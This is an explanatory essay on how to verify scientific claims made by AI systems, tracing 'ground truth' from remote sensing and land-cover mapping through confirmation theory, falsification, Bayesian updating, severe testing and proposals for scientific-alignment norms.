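# What counts as ground truth when checking scientific claims made by AI systems

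## What ground truth means and what has to be checked

Ground truth is what people take as the correct answer when they check a claim or a system. In most of science, someone has to collect it. AI systems now produce predictions, hypotheses and whole research reports in the empirical sciences faster than laboratories can test them, so it matters what their output is compared with and how far to trust the comparison.

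Nearly all of these are learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A learned system may do one narrow job, such as turning a satellite image into a map that marks each point as forest, water, crops or something else. An AI scientist is an agent that carries out several steps of research, such as reading papers, analysing data and proposing hypotheses, and its output may be a long argument with many separate claims. Land-cover mapping, the narrow job, is a good place to learn what checking involves because the facts are easy to picture and the phrase "ground truth" got its technical meaning in that field.

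### Where the term comes from

Woodhouse (2021), in *On ‘ground’ truth and why we should abandon the term*, uses the *Oxford English Dictionary* to trace the phrase to an 1833 poem, where it means a fundamental truth. The technical sense belongs to remote sensing, the measurement of the Earth's surface from aircraft and satellites. In this sense, ground truth was what an observer on the spot would record, as opposed to what the instrument overhead registered. Woodhouse found the term in CIA papers on aerial reconnaissance from January and February 1964. One defines it in a footnote and another uses it without explanation, so specialists were probably already using it. The earliest open publication he mentions is a 1965 conference volume.

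Hoffer (1971), in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, reported that the term "ground truth" had already fallen out of favour, because observers on the ground sometimes recorded false data and because so many variables affect a scene that one may wonder what the truth is. He preferred "surface observations". He also showed how easily a correct observation can become the wrong one to use. In his laboratory's work on the temperature of water bodies, a two-hour gap between the surface reading and the flight overhead was critical.

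A NASA manual for mapping land cover from the Landsat satellites shows the step towards machine learning, in which ground observations became examples for training a program as well as a check on its results. *Procedures for Gathering Ground Truth Information* (Joyce, 1978) drew on a project in Mississippi in which field workers picked out plots of uniform cover, such as an evenly planted soybean field. Joyce recommended plots of about 16 hectares, enough to give around 30 of the satellite's data cells. A computer program used those cells to work out the typical reflected light of each cover type, then assigned each remaining cell to its most probable type. Joyce called the plots "training sample sites" because they served to "train" the computer to "recognize" the same cover elsewhere.

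Machine learning works in the same way on a larger scale, and there "ground truth" came to mean the labels themselves. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes the common usage, in which a ground truth is a dataset that people regard as holding the true values and use both to train and to evaluate models. Woodhouse counted more than three times as many articles using the term in computer science and engineering as in remote sensing.

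In this usage, ground truth need not come from observation on the ground. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (Offenhuber, 2025) draws on conversations with machine-learning experts and recent literature to identify three meanings of the term. Some use it to mean the best available external check. Others mean whatever labels were assigned, whether by people or by AI models. A third group rejects the idea of a single correct label and treats disagreement among labellers as useful information.

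### The fact, the reference standard and the answer key

Whether a ten-metre square of land in Maine was under cultivation in 2023 is a fact about what was growing there. That fact would be the same if no satellite had passed over and nobody had made a map.

The reference standard is the measurement, procedure or judgement that someone uses in place of the fact. For the square in Maine, it could be the farmer's own report, a surveyor's visit, or the opinion of two people looking at a sharp aerial photograph. Woodhouse points out that measurement science has a more modest name for the result, an "accepted reference value". He finds "ground truth" a fair description only for crop type, because a field either is wheat or is not, and a person standing in it can see which. Other kinds of land cover are harder to judge. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (Foody, 2024) cites a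 study of a fragmented Amazon landscape in which expert agreement was 92.1% for primary forest and only 48.8% for regrown forest.

The answer key is the fixed set of answers that a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems, uses to score them. Someone compiles the key once from a reference standard, and every system is then scored against that same key, including any errors in it.

In *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps*, Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues (2026) trained lightweight classifiers to separate cultivated from uncultivated land in Maine. They took their labels from the Cropland Data Layer, the US Department of Agriculture's yearly crop map. That map is the standard reference for American crops, but it is itself the output of a classifier trained on farmers' reports and satellite images. The new classifiers scored about 93.7% against its labels. Two people, working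 blind, then labelled 385 random points by eye. One of the new maps matched their labels at 95.3% of the points (about 367), and the government map matched them at 91.7% (about 353).

On those points, a model that reproduced the government map exactly would have scored perfectly with that map as the answer key, but the two human readers would have judged about one in twelve of its answers wrong. The evidence covers only a single block of one state in one year, and the readers are also a reference standard with errors of their own. Even so, it shows that when a system and its answer key disagree, the answer key may be wrong.

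*Ground Verification and Accuracy Assessment*, from the University Consortium for Geographic Information Science (UCGIS), gives the usual rule that the reference must be more accurate than the map being tested. The government labels seem to have failed this rule at the 385 points. Gaps elsewhere are larger, and errors of that size need to be accounted for separately. *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* (Saif, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found that a coarse official label and a finer reference label differed on 21% of pixels in one American dataset and 42% in another.

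Even with careful labellers, the score depends on how researchers combine their labels into an answer key. Brown, Brumby and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic World, Near real-time global 10 m land use land cover mapping*, tested Google's Dynamic World land-cover map on 409 image tiles they had set aside, each about five kilometres across and labelled by three experts. The map scored 88.4% on the pixels that all three experts had labelled alike. The score fell to 73.8% when the team also included pixels that only one or two experts had labelled, provided nobody disagreed, and to 71.3% when two experts could outvote the third. The map and the experts' labels were the same each time. The first rule kept about 28 million pixels and the second kept 68 million, and the pixels that only the second rule kept were presumably harder to classify.

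The choice of categories has a similar effect. Högberg and colleagues describe a team that trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types and got 74% accuracy. The team then merged the types into 5, trained again, and got 92%.

Changing the reference standard can reverse a ranking. *Global 10 m Land Use Land Cover Datasets* (Venter et al., 2022) scored three global maps against Dynamic World's expert labels and then against a European field survey.

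| Map | Agreement with labels drawn on satellite images, worldwide | Agreement with field survey, European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Esri Land Cover | 75% | 63% |
| Dynamic World | 72% | 66% |
| WorldCover | 65% | 71% |

The people labelling images worked in blocks of at least 50 by 50 metres, so they could count a garden among houses as built-up land. The European surveyors recorded what lay within 1.5 metres of a point, so they would record the same garden as grass. WorldCover was trained on finer labels than the other two maps, and it scored highest against the finer European reference. The comparisons also cover different parts of the world, so block size may not explain all of the difference in results. Still, anyone choosing the best map first has to decide whether such a garden should count as grass or as built-up land.

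### Why mathematics is easier

In mathematics, the fact and its stand-in are nearly the same. A mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in the language of a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Coq or Isabelle. The program then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the proof passes, the theorem holds, whoever or whatever wrote it. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the informal one.

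This works because everything needed to check a theorem is on the page. Whether a protein makes a cell divide, or how much a doubling of carbon dioxide warms the planet, depends on cells and on the climate, which no program can inspect by reading the argument. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) describes two more obstacles. The natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms (quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are not consistent with each other), and translating an informal problem into formal statements can introduce errors. Software can catch bad algebra or mismatched units in a scientific paper, but a paper can pass all such checks and still make false claims about the world.

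### Held-out data and null models

Held-out data are data that played no part in producing the claim under test. A learned system can do well on its own training examples by memorising them, so its score on them means little. Mughees and colleagues placed their 192 patches of land on a grid with a spacing of about 8 kilometres, fitted their classifiers on 172 of them and kept 20 for the final score. Each 30-metre cell of the government map gives the same label to nine neighbouring 10-metre pixels. If they had shuffled single pixels instead of keeping patches whole, some pixels from the same cell would have been in both the training and test sets, and the classifiers would have trained on labels that were also used to test them.

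A null model describes what the data would look like if the claimed effect did not exist. If the claim is that a map can tell farmland from everything else, the null model might be a map that marks every square as uncultivated. Only about 3% of Maine was cultivated in 2023, so this null map would be about 97% accurate over the whole state. Mughees and colleagues chose patches with more farmland, about 22%, where the null map would be about 78% accurate. That 78% is the baseline for their reported accuracy of 93.7%. They also report the average of the accuracies on the two classes, which was 90.8% for their map and would be 50% for the null map.

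### The kinds of claim and what would settle each

A single paragraph of an AI scientist's report can contain several kinds of claims, and evidence that settles one may not settle another. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A value or prediction | Crops will cover 3% of the state next year | A measurement of the same quantity, for the same place and time, that the system could not have seen |
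| The existence of something | There is a clearing inside this forest | A confirmed observation; for a denial, a search that would have found it |
| An association | Farmers abandon fields near rivers more often | The same pattern in held-out data, stronger than a null model would produce |
| The effect of an intervention | Paying farmers to stop ploughing riverbanks brings back grass | A comparison of land with and without payment, best if chance decides which land gets it |
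| A mechanism | The grass returns because unploughed soil no longer washes away | Evidence for each link, and tests in which blocking a link removes the effect |
| Novelty | Nobody had reported this pattern before | A search of earlier work, which can refute the claim but never quite prove it |
| Unaided discovery | The system found the pattern without human help | A record of the data, prompts and hints it received and of the choices people made |

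Even when a claim is just a value, the reference used to check it may measure something slightly different. Woodhouse describes a comparison of weather station and satellite measurements of albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects, in Greenland. Each station on the ice measured an area of about 350 square metres, while one satellite pixel covered about 214,000. The stations overestimated the albedo of the wider area by up to 10%. The satellite gave the more reliable figure for anyone who wanted the albedo of the wider area, as climate modellers do.

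Checking an association mainly means comparing it with a null model. Suppose a system reports that 60 of 100 abandoned fields lie within a kilometre of a river. If half of all fields in the region lie that close, a null model in which rivers make no difference predicts about 50, and chance alone would give 60 or more in roughly 3 samples out of 100. But if the system tried 40 such features, including roads, slopes and soil types, chance alone would produce about one result this strong, which makes the river result less convincing.

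Cornelio and colleagues define a hypothesis as a testable and falsifiable statement about a systematic relationship between two or more variables. This definition covers associations, interventions and mechanisms, which need different evidence. Grass may be more common on land whose owners take the payment because those owners had the poorest fields and were giving up on them anyway. Assigning the payments at random would rule out that explanation, but it wouldn't show why the grass came back. The farmers may have spent the money on fences that kept the cattle out.

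Whether a finding is new and whether an AI system made it unaided are separate questions from whether it is true. Both are easy to get wrong when the system has trained on much of the published literature, because it may reproduce an old result that its users have never seen. Human help is also hard to detect afterwards. People who chose the dataset, framed the question or picked the best of fifty outputs did part of the work, and anyone deciding whether to rely on the system for the next problem needs to know how much they did.

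### The order of work

The first question is whether the rules of scientific method are definite enough to write down and apply to a machine's claim. The checker then finds out what serves as the reference in the field and allows for the errors in it. The reference is usually a measurement in physics, weather forecasting or materials science, but it is often less direct in biology, medicine or social science. Tests on existing data come next because they are inexpensive, followed by new experiments and replication, which means repeating a study with new data to see whether its result recurs. Where no test is feasible, experts, the published literature or an AI judge (a language model that scores the output of AI systems) may have to substitute for one. After that, the checker looks at how the system reached its answer and whether its explanation holds up as well as its prediction did.

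## Whether the scientific method can be written down as a standard

A proof assistant checks whether a proof establishes a theorem, and anyone can rerun the check. A similar standard for the empirical sciences would be a rule that takes a hypothesis and a body of evidence and returns "supported", "refuted" or "neither", perhaps with a number attached. Philosophers call the search for such a rule confirmation theory. Hájek and Joyce, in *Confirmation*, describe its aim as codifying, in full generality, how observations bear on hypotheses, including the usual case in which evidence supports a hypothesis without proving it. With such a rule, someone checking an AI system's claim would only have to apply it.

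### A logic of confirmation

The philosopher Carl Hempel wanted criteria for judging whether evidence supports a hypothesis. They would be as formal as those of deductive logic, so people could apply them without knowing what the hypothesis was about. Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)*, argued that no set of rules could lead from data to the theory that best explains them. The atomic theory of matter, for example, uses concepts such as "electron" and "valence" that appear nowhere in a description of the laboratory results, so the rules would have to include a way to introduce them. A sound hypothesis might even come from a dream. Hempel's criteria would therefore apply only to the relation between a hypothesis and the evidence, whether the hypothesis came from a chemist or a language model.

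Hempel showed that the obvious rule for judging evidence gives different results when the same claim is worded differently. Under that rule, a black raven supports "all ravens are black", a white raven counts against it, and everything else is irrelevant. "Whatever is not black is not a raven" has the same content, yet under the rule a red pencil supports it and a black raven does not. If equivalent statements must get equal support, a red pencil also supports "all ravens are black". Hempel accepted this conclusion and attributed the apparent paradox to what people already know about pencils.

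Hempel (1945) then gave his own definition of confirmation in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*. An observation report directly confirms a hypothesis if it entails what the hypothesis would assert in a world containing only the objects in the report. For example, a report covering only Eve and Frank directly confirms the hypothesis that everybody likes somebody if it entails that each of them likes Eve or Frank. A report also confirms whatever follows logically from the hypotheses it directly confirms. The direct test works for any mixture of "all" and "some", and a computer could carry it out.

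Hempel's definition of confirmation covers only claims in observational terms. It excludes a law about how quartz rotates polarised light, because nobody can see that a ray is polarised and no list of observations logically entails that it is. The definition also has no degrees, so it gives the same verdict for one black raven as for ten thousand. Hempel divided a test into three phases and regarded only the second, comparing the hypothesis with the reported result, as purely logical. In the first, a scientist runs the experiment and accepts a report of the result. In the third, someone accepts the hypothesis, rejects it or waits for more evidence, and Hempel left open whether logical rules could cover that decision.

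Rudolf Carnap tried to define how strongly a given body of evidence supports a hypothesis. His *Inductive Logic and Science* describes this degree of support as a number between 0 and 1 that logic alone determines once the evidence and the hypothesis are given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains the simplest of his rules. If there are four objects, and each is either black or not, there are 16 possible arrangements. Carnap grouped the arrangements by the number of black objects, from none to four. He gave each of the five groups a probability of 1/5 and divided it equally among the arrangements in the group. The one arrangement with four black objects therefore gets 1/5, while each of the six arrangements with two black objects gets 1/30.

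Under this rule, the probability that the third object is black starts at 1/2 and rises to 3/4 once the first two turn out black. If all 16 arrangements had started out equally probable, it would have stayed at 1/2 whatever colour the first two were. Learning from experience therefore depends on the starting probabilities, and logic does not single out one set of them. Carnap soon described a whole family of rules with an adjustable number, λ (lambda), that controls the speed of learning. If *k* of the first *n* objects are black, the probability that the next one is black is (*k* + λ/2) / (*n* + λ). After two black objects out of two, this probability is 1 for λ = 0, 0.75 for λ = 2 and 0.58 for λ = 10. Carnap at one stage compared choosing among such rules to replacing a saw or a car that no longer suits its owner.

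The simplest rule can give a general law a very low probability even when every observation fits it. If the first *n* of *N* objects observed are all black, the probability that all *N* are black is (*n* + 1) / (*N* + 1). With a million objects and a thousand observations, this is about 0.001, although the probability that the next object is black is 0.999. With infinitely many objects, the law's probability is zero, however many black ones have been observed. Carnap replied that confidence in the next instance can replace confidence in the law, and later logicians built systems that avoid the zero. Carnap's detailed rules also covered only a simple language without measured quantities such as temperature.

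Hilary Putnam showed a limit on any computable rule of this kind. Since a program can calculate the rule's predictions, another program can generate a sequence that contradicts them whenever the rule assigns one a high probability. Every observation in the sequence fits a definite law, but using the rule never leads to accepting that law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Carnap took up Putnam's suggestion of letting the verdict depend on which hypotheses scientists had proposed, and in what order. Putnam's proof does not apply to a standard that depends on this history.

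### Goodman's "grue"

Nelson Goodman, who had helped Hempel with his definition, published the best-known objection to purely formal rules in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called an object "grue" if it is examined before a chosen future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have the same logical form and fit every observation so far, so a rule based only on form has to support them equally. Yet they predict different colors for every emerald not examined before that date.

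"Grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a date, since someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would need a date to define "green". Carnap proposed restricting the basic vocabulary to words that describe qualities without reference to place or time. That works once people have chosen the vocabulary, but the choice depends on what they already believe about the world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction*, Carnap's attempt to define support from the form of sentences alone failed.

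The same difficulty arises with learned systems. Two models can give the same output for every example in a dataset and different outputs for the next one, and neither the dataset nor the form of the models shows which is the "grue" model.

### Falsification

Karl Popper thought the search for an inductive logic was a mistake, and in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems* he called its difficulties insurmountable. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1934) proposed a deductive method of testing instead, which begins only after someone has advanced a hypothesis. The scientist deduces a prediction from the hypothesis and compares it with observation. By ordinary deductive logic, a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, though no number of white swans can prove it.

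The method needs no starting probabilities, and it discourages researchers from collecting easy confirmations, because a success counts only if the test could have failed. Wu and Rajtmajer, in *From Philosophy to NLU*, trace preregistration to Popper's ideas. Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting data, so readers can tell a test from a search for patterns.

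One objection concerns the form of claims. Hempel used examples like those below to show that, if there are infinitely many objects, whether observations can prove or refute a claim depends on how it combines "all" and "some".

| Claim | Can a finite set of observations prove it? | Can a finite set refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| This object turns blue or green | Yes | Yes |
| There are blue roses | Yes | No |
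| All swans are white | No | Yes |
| Every substance dissolves in some solvent | No | No |

If science admitted only falsifiable claims, it would exclude "there are blue roses" and most claims like the one about solvents. In practice, checkers make such claims falsifiable by adding limits. For example, "there is a clearing inside this forest" becomes falsifiable once the forest has a boundary and a search could cover all of it. Someone has to set those limits, and an AI system that reports "some compound of this type will work" hasn't done so.

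The other objection is that predictions rarely follow from one hypothesis alone. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist, argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment tests a group of assumptions together. If the prediction fails, the physicist learns that at least one assumption is wrong but not which one. Hempel noted in a footnote, for example, that predicting how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight requires mechanics and optics as well as general relativity. W. V. Quine went further in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). He held that people can keep any statement, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs, and that even the laws of logic are open to revision.

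Two episodes in astronomy show why a rule about failed predictions cannot determine whether the theory or some other assumption is wrong. In the 1840s Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, dropped the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets, and calculated where another one should be. Observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position in 1846. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, and Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity. In both cases Le Verrier defended Newton's theory by changing an auxiliary assumption, one that the prediction needs in addition to the theory, but he was right only about Uranus.

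Popper knew that logic alone could not stop people from rescuing a theory in this way. The chapter *Falsifiability* in his book describes theories as falsifiable only if scientists make certain decisions about method. He wanted them to reject rescues that make a theory harder to test. The extra planet near Uranus met that standard because astronomers could look for it, but so did the one near Mercury. The standard keeps theories testable, but astronomers still had to search to find out whether each planet existed.

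### Bayesian updating

Bayes' theorem offers a way to work out how much the evidence should count against each hypothesis. A Bayesian gives each hypothesis a prior probability before seeing the evidence. The posterior probability is the prior multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence.

Suppose a hypothesis H has a prior of 0.9, and an independent auxiliary assumption A, such as "the instrument works", has a prior of 0.6. Together they rule out a result that then occurs. If at least one of them is false, the result had a probability of 0.5.

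| Case | Prior | Probability of the result | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and A both true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H true, A false | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| H false, A true | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Both false | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 0.23, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. H falls only from 0.9 to about 0.78, while A falls from 0.6 to about 0.13, so the failed prediction is mostly evidence against the instrument. If the team had checked the instrument beforehand and raised the prior of A to 0.95, the same result would have cut H to about 0.31 and left A at about 0.66. This is a practical reason to test the auxiliaries before the hypothesis. By this arithmetic, a team that skips that step can justifiably blame the auxiliaries for almost any failed prediction.

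Bayesian updating also explains the raven paradox. Observing a red pencil supports "all ravens are black", but only very slightly, because the world contains far more non-black things than ravens. One calculation handles both degrees of support and auxiliary assumptions, and a program can run it.

The numbers are hard to justify. Suppose a result is ten times as probable if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. A reader with a prior of 0.5 moves to 0.91, and a sceptic with a prior of 0.01 moves to 0.09. Three independent results of that strength would move them to 0.999 and 0.91, so evidence can bring them together, but most claims don't get three such results. The 0.5 in the table is even harder to justify than the priors, because it is the probability of the result if something unspecified is wrong, and nobody can calculate that without listing what might be wrong.

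Old evidence raises another problem. If scientists were already certain of a fact before anyone proposed the theory, the fact has probability 1, and conditioning on it leaves the theory's probability unchanged. Mercury's orbit would then lend no support to Einstein's theory, though physicists regard it as some of the best early evidence. Bayesians have proposed repairs, such as starting from the probability the theory would have had before the fact was known. That starting point is hard to determine for a model trained on most of the literature.

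### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, keeps Popper's demand for risky tests and uses probability to measure how severe a test is. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) and later work, she holds that a claim passes a severe test when the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. This probability describes how the test procedure performs, so the claim doesn't need a prior probability.

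Suppose an experiment finds a mean effect of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.2, and the errors follow the normal distribution. The severity for "the effect exceeds 0.1" is the probability that the experiment would give a mean no higher than 0.4 if the effect were only 0.1. That probability is 93%, because 0.4 lies 1.5 standard errors above 0.1.

| Claim | Distance of the observed mean, in standard errors | Severity |
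|---|---|---|
| The effect exceeds 0 | 2.0 | 0.98 |
| The effect exceeds 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.93 |
| The effect exceeds 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| The effect exceeds 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.31 |

The same data can be good evidence for a small effect and poor evidence for a large one. When an AI-written report moves from "there is a significant effect" to "there is a substantial effect", it has often moved from a claim the data support well to one they support poorly.

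Severity also depends on how the result was found. If a system tested 20 unrelated features and reported only the best, the severity for "this effect exceeds 0" falls from 0.98 to 0.63, because the best of 20 features with no effect would stay below 0.4 about 63% of the time. A Bayesian with a separate prior for each feature would ignore the other 19, and the two schools have argued about this for decades. Mayo's approach has a practical advantage for a checker, who can count the attempts if the system kept a log. Some teams now have AI agents run a series of falsification tests on a hypothesis while controlling the overall error rate.

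Critics reply that a claim can pass a severe test and still probably be false. If 1 in 1,000 compounds proposed by a system works, a test that passes 95% of the working compounds and 5% of the others will pass about 51 of every 1,000, and only about one of those will work. Mayo answers that the 1 in 1,000 describes the pool of compounds and is not evidence about any one of them. That may be fair when a chemist proposes a single compound for good reasons. It is less convincing when a system proposes thousands, because the quality of the pool is often the best information available. A checker would do well to report both the test's error rate and the share of the system's earlier proposals that held up.

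Both calculations also assume a statistical model, such as independent measurements with normally distributed errors. If the model is wrong, the calculated severity is wrong too, so Duhem's problem also applies to the statistical assumptions.

### Solomonoff's universal rule

Ray Solomonoff, who had studied under Carnap in Chicago, published a rule in 1964 that appears to need no choice of prior. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the data. A program that is *L* bits long gets the weight 2^−*L*, so each extra bit halves the weight. The rule discards all programs whose output doesn't begin with the observed data. To predict the next observation, it adds up the weights of the remaining programs that output each possible value next. Simple hypotheses dominate at first, but complicated ones can replace them if the data rule out the simpler ones.

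A theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978 supports the rule. If any computable process, including one with random elements, generates the data, then the total expected squared error of the rule's predicted probabilities stays below a fixed limit, however long the sequence runs. The limit grows with the length of the shortest program for the process. The expected errors therefore shrink toward zero, and nobody has to list the right hypothesis beforehand.

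But nobody can apply the rule exactly, because that would require knowing what every program will eventually output, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine even whether a program will stop. Approximations get closer with more computing time, but there is no general way to tell how close they are. Putnam's argument suggests that no computer could run a rule this general, since any rule that a computer can run has patterns it will never learn.

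The rule also depends on the choice of machine, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which makes no difference in the long run but can affect which hypothesis is favored when data are limited. A shift of 20 bits in the relative length of two hypotheses changes their odds by a factor of about a million. Somebody could design a machine on which "grue" is shorter than "green". The choice of machine plays the role that λ and the choice of vocabulary played for Carnap.

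### Local facts instead of a universal rule

John Norton concludes from failures like these that there is no universal rule. His article "A Material Theory of Induction" (2003) compares two inferences of the same form: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. Only the first is a good inference, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element generally share their melting point, whereas "wax" covers many different mixtures. Norton argues that an inference is justified entirely by facts about its subject, not by its logical form.

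This explains why a few samples can be enough in chemistry when thousands may not be in nutrition research. It also means checkers can ask of any generalisation which fact makes the cases studied a fair guide to the others. The usual objection is that people learned the licensing fact by induction too, so it needs another fact to license it, and so on without end. Norton replies that scientific facts support one another in a network, like the stones of an arch, and that none stands without support. Whether or not this reply succeeds, a standard built on his view would differ from field to field and change as scientists learned more.

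In *Against Method* (1975), Paul Feyerabend rejected all fixed standards, arguing that scientists have broken every methodological rule at some point and that progress sometimes depended on it. His main example is Galileo. To the naked eye, Mars and Venus vary in brightness much less than they should if Copernicus was right about their distances. Through the telescope they varied about as much as his theory predicted, but nobody could yet explain well how a telescope worked or why it should be reliable for observing the sky. Someone who applied falsification strictly would have dropped the Copernican view. Feyerabend summed up his position as "anything goes", which he later described as what a rationalist would have to exclaim after a close look at history.

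His cases are stronger evidence about which ideas to pursue than about which to accept. Galileo was right to keep working on a theory that seemed to conflict with observation. But the theory still had to pass tests, and nobody detected the shift it predicted in the stars' positions until Friedrich Bessel measured it in 1838. A standard that stopped an AI system from exploring an apparently refuted idea could do harm, but that is no reason to require less evidence when a system presents the idea as established.

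### What early discovery programs had written down

Programmers began to turn parts of the scientific method into software in the 1960s. DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and colleagues started at Stanford in 1965, worked out the structure of organic molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of the fragments a molecule breaks into. The program listed the structures that the chemical formula allowed and used the spectrum to exclude some. It then predicted a spectrum for each remaining structure and ranked the structures by how well their predicted spectra matched the measured one. Chemists had supplied the problem and the rules for how atoms bond and how molecules break up. A later program, Meta-DENDRAL, found new fragmentation rules for some families of steroids, and the team published the rules in a chemistry journal in 1976. Chemists had again chosen the families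 and the form a rule could take.

BACON, which Pat Langley began in the late 1970s and developed with Herbert Simon and others, used a few rules of thumb to look for laws in tables of numbers. If two quantities rose together, it computed their ratio. If one rose while the other fell, it computed their product. If a quantity stayed constant, it reported a law. The table shows how these rules lead to Kepler's third law, using simplified numbers for the distance D of three planets from their star and the time P that each takes to orbit it.

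| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so the program tries D/P, which falls. D rises while D/P falls, so it multiplies them and gets D²/P. That rises while D/P falls, so it multiplies those two and finds that D³/P² is constant. Three steps are enough only because someone had already removed the noise and chosen the right two quantities to compare, a choice Kepler had to work out for himself.

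The robot scientist Adam, built by Ross King and colleagues in Wales, also ran laboratory experiments. King's team reported in 2009 that Adam had studied yeast enzymes whose genes nobody had identified. Adam searched for similar genes in other organisms, proposed candidates in yeast, chose strains that lacked the candidate gene, grew them with different nutrients and analysed the growth curves. It tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its experiments supported 12 of the hypotheses. The team then confirmed some of the conclusions by hand. Adam completed the cycle from hypothesis to experiment without help, but its builders had given it a model of yeast metabolism, a single form of hypothesis ("this gene codes for that enzyme") and a single type of experiment.

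More recent programs also check formulas against theory. Cornelio and colleagues describe AI-Descartes, which proposes formulas that fit the data and then uses a theorem prover to measure how far each one is from anything derivable from a set of axioms. AI-Hilbert builds the axioms into the search and can return a certificate that its formula follows from them, if the formula is a polynomial or, in some cases, a ratio of polynomials. People write the axioms for both programs. AI-Descartes can compare rival sets and pick the one that fits the data best, but it doesn't write a new set.

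In each of these programs, the formal part works because people had already decided what a hypothesis looks like, which facts matter and what to take for granted. Systems built on language models start with far fewer of these decisions made. Wu and Rajtmajer found that the meaning of "hypothesis" varies between AI research tasks. It can mean a loose idea, a finding copied from a published paper, or a complete proposal with background and a test plan. A score for "hypothesis generation" may therefore measure something that no experiment could refute.

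### Building scientific norms into AI systems

Some researchers now want to train AI systems to follow the standards. In *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026) argue that making a model helpful, harmless and honest in general does not make it good at science. They also argue that developers, left to themselves, optimise whatever is easy to measure, such as benchmark scores or conference acceptances. They propose five norms, and the last column of the table shows a decision that each norm leaves to people.

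| Norm | What it requires | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Each conclusion leads back to evidence and reasoning | Whether that evidence is relevant |
| Coherence | Results agree with one another and with established knowledge, or the system flags the conflict | Which side of a conflict is wrong |
| Verifiability | Others can check the output against nature and earlier results | Which check is good enough |
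| Calibration | Stated uncertainties are accurate | Which past cases to use for measuring accuracy |
| Intelligibility | Scientists can find out what drives a result and where it stops applying | How much understanding is enough |

Thais and colleagues accept that the norms take different forms in different fields. Chemists usually verify a result by having another laboratory repeat the experiment. Astronomers cannot repeat a supernova, so they look for independent lines of evidence that support the same conclusion.

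One way to apply the norms would be a "scientific constitution", a list of principles that a model uses during training to criticise and revise its own answers. A principle might require the model to agree with established findings or state where it departs from them. Another way is to reward each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer, so that a correct prediction from a bad argument gets a smaller reward. Thais and colleagues think science is well suited to this because philosophers and methodologists have already put most of its norms into words, which is not true of human preferences in general.

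Scientists may agree on the wording of these principles, but they agree less on how to apply them. Thais and colleagues cite a 1977 essay collection by Thomas Kuhn, who listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as marks of a good theory. Kuhn argued that these work as values and cannot serve as rules. Two scientists can hold all five, weigh them differently and choose different theories without either making a mistake. Thais and colleagues list conflicts between principles as an open problem, along with whether a constitution would improve a model's reasoning or only make it look better. Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't report a model trained in this way. Other researchers have begun to audit the reasoning of AI systems against similar norms.

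Researchers also disagree about whether it should matter how a system reaches its answer. For Thais and colleagues, a correct prediction from an opaque process fails the norm of traceability. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, would replace after-the-fact explanations of opaque models with tests by qualified experts, who would check the predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. The better approach depends on the claim. A long record of accurate forecasts is enough to justify relying on a model to forecast tomorrow's rainfall, but not to justify accepting its explanation of why the rain falls, since two different mechanisms can produce the same forecasts.

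### Which parts can be written down

The land-use claim, that paying farmers to stop ploughing riverbanks brings back grass, shows how much a written standard can cover. A team could register the plan before the season starts: 200 riverbank plots, a random draw to decide which half gets the payment, a survey in July, and a rule that the claim fails unless grass cover on the paid plots is at least ten percentage points higher. The plan could also set a 5% limit on the chance that the claim passes when the payments have no effect. A program can check every line of this, including whether the team registered the plan before the survey, ran the promised analysis and counted all its attempts. It can also check that the report doesn't contradict itself, that the percentages add up and that the stated probabilities obey the laws of probability.

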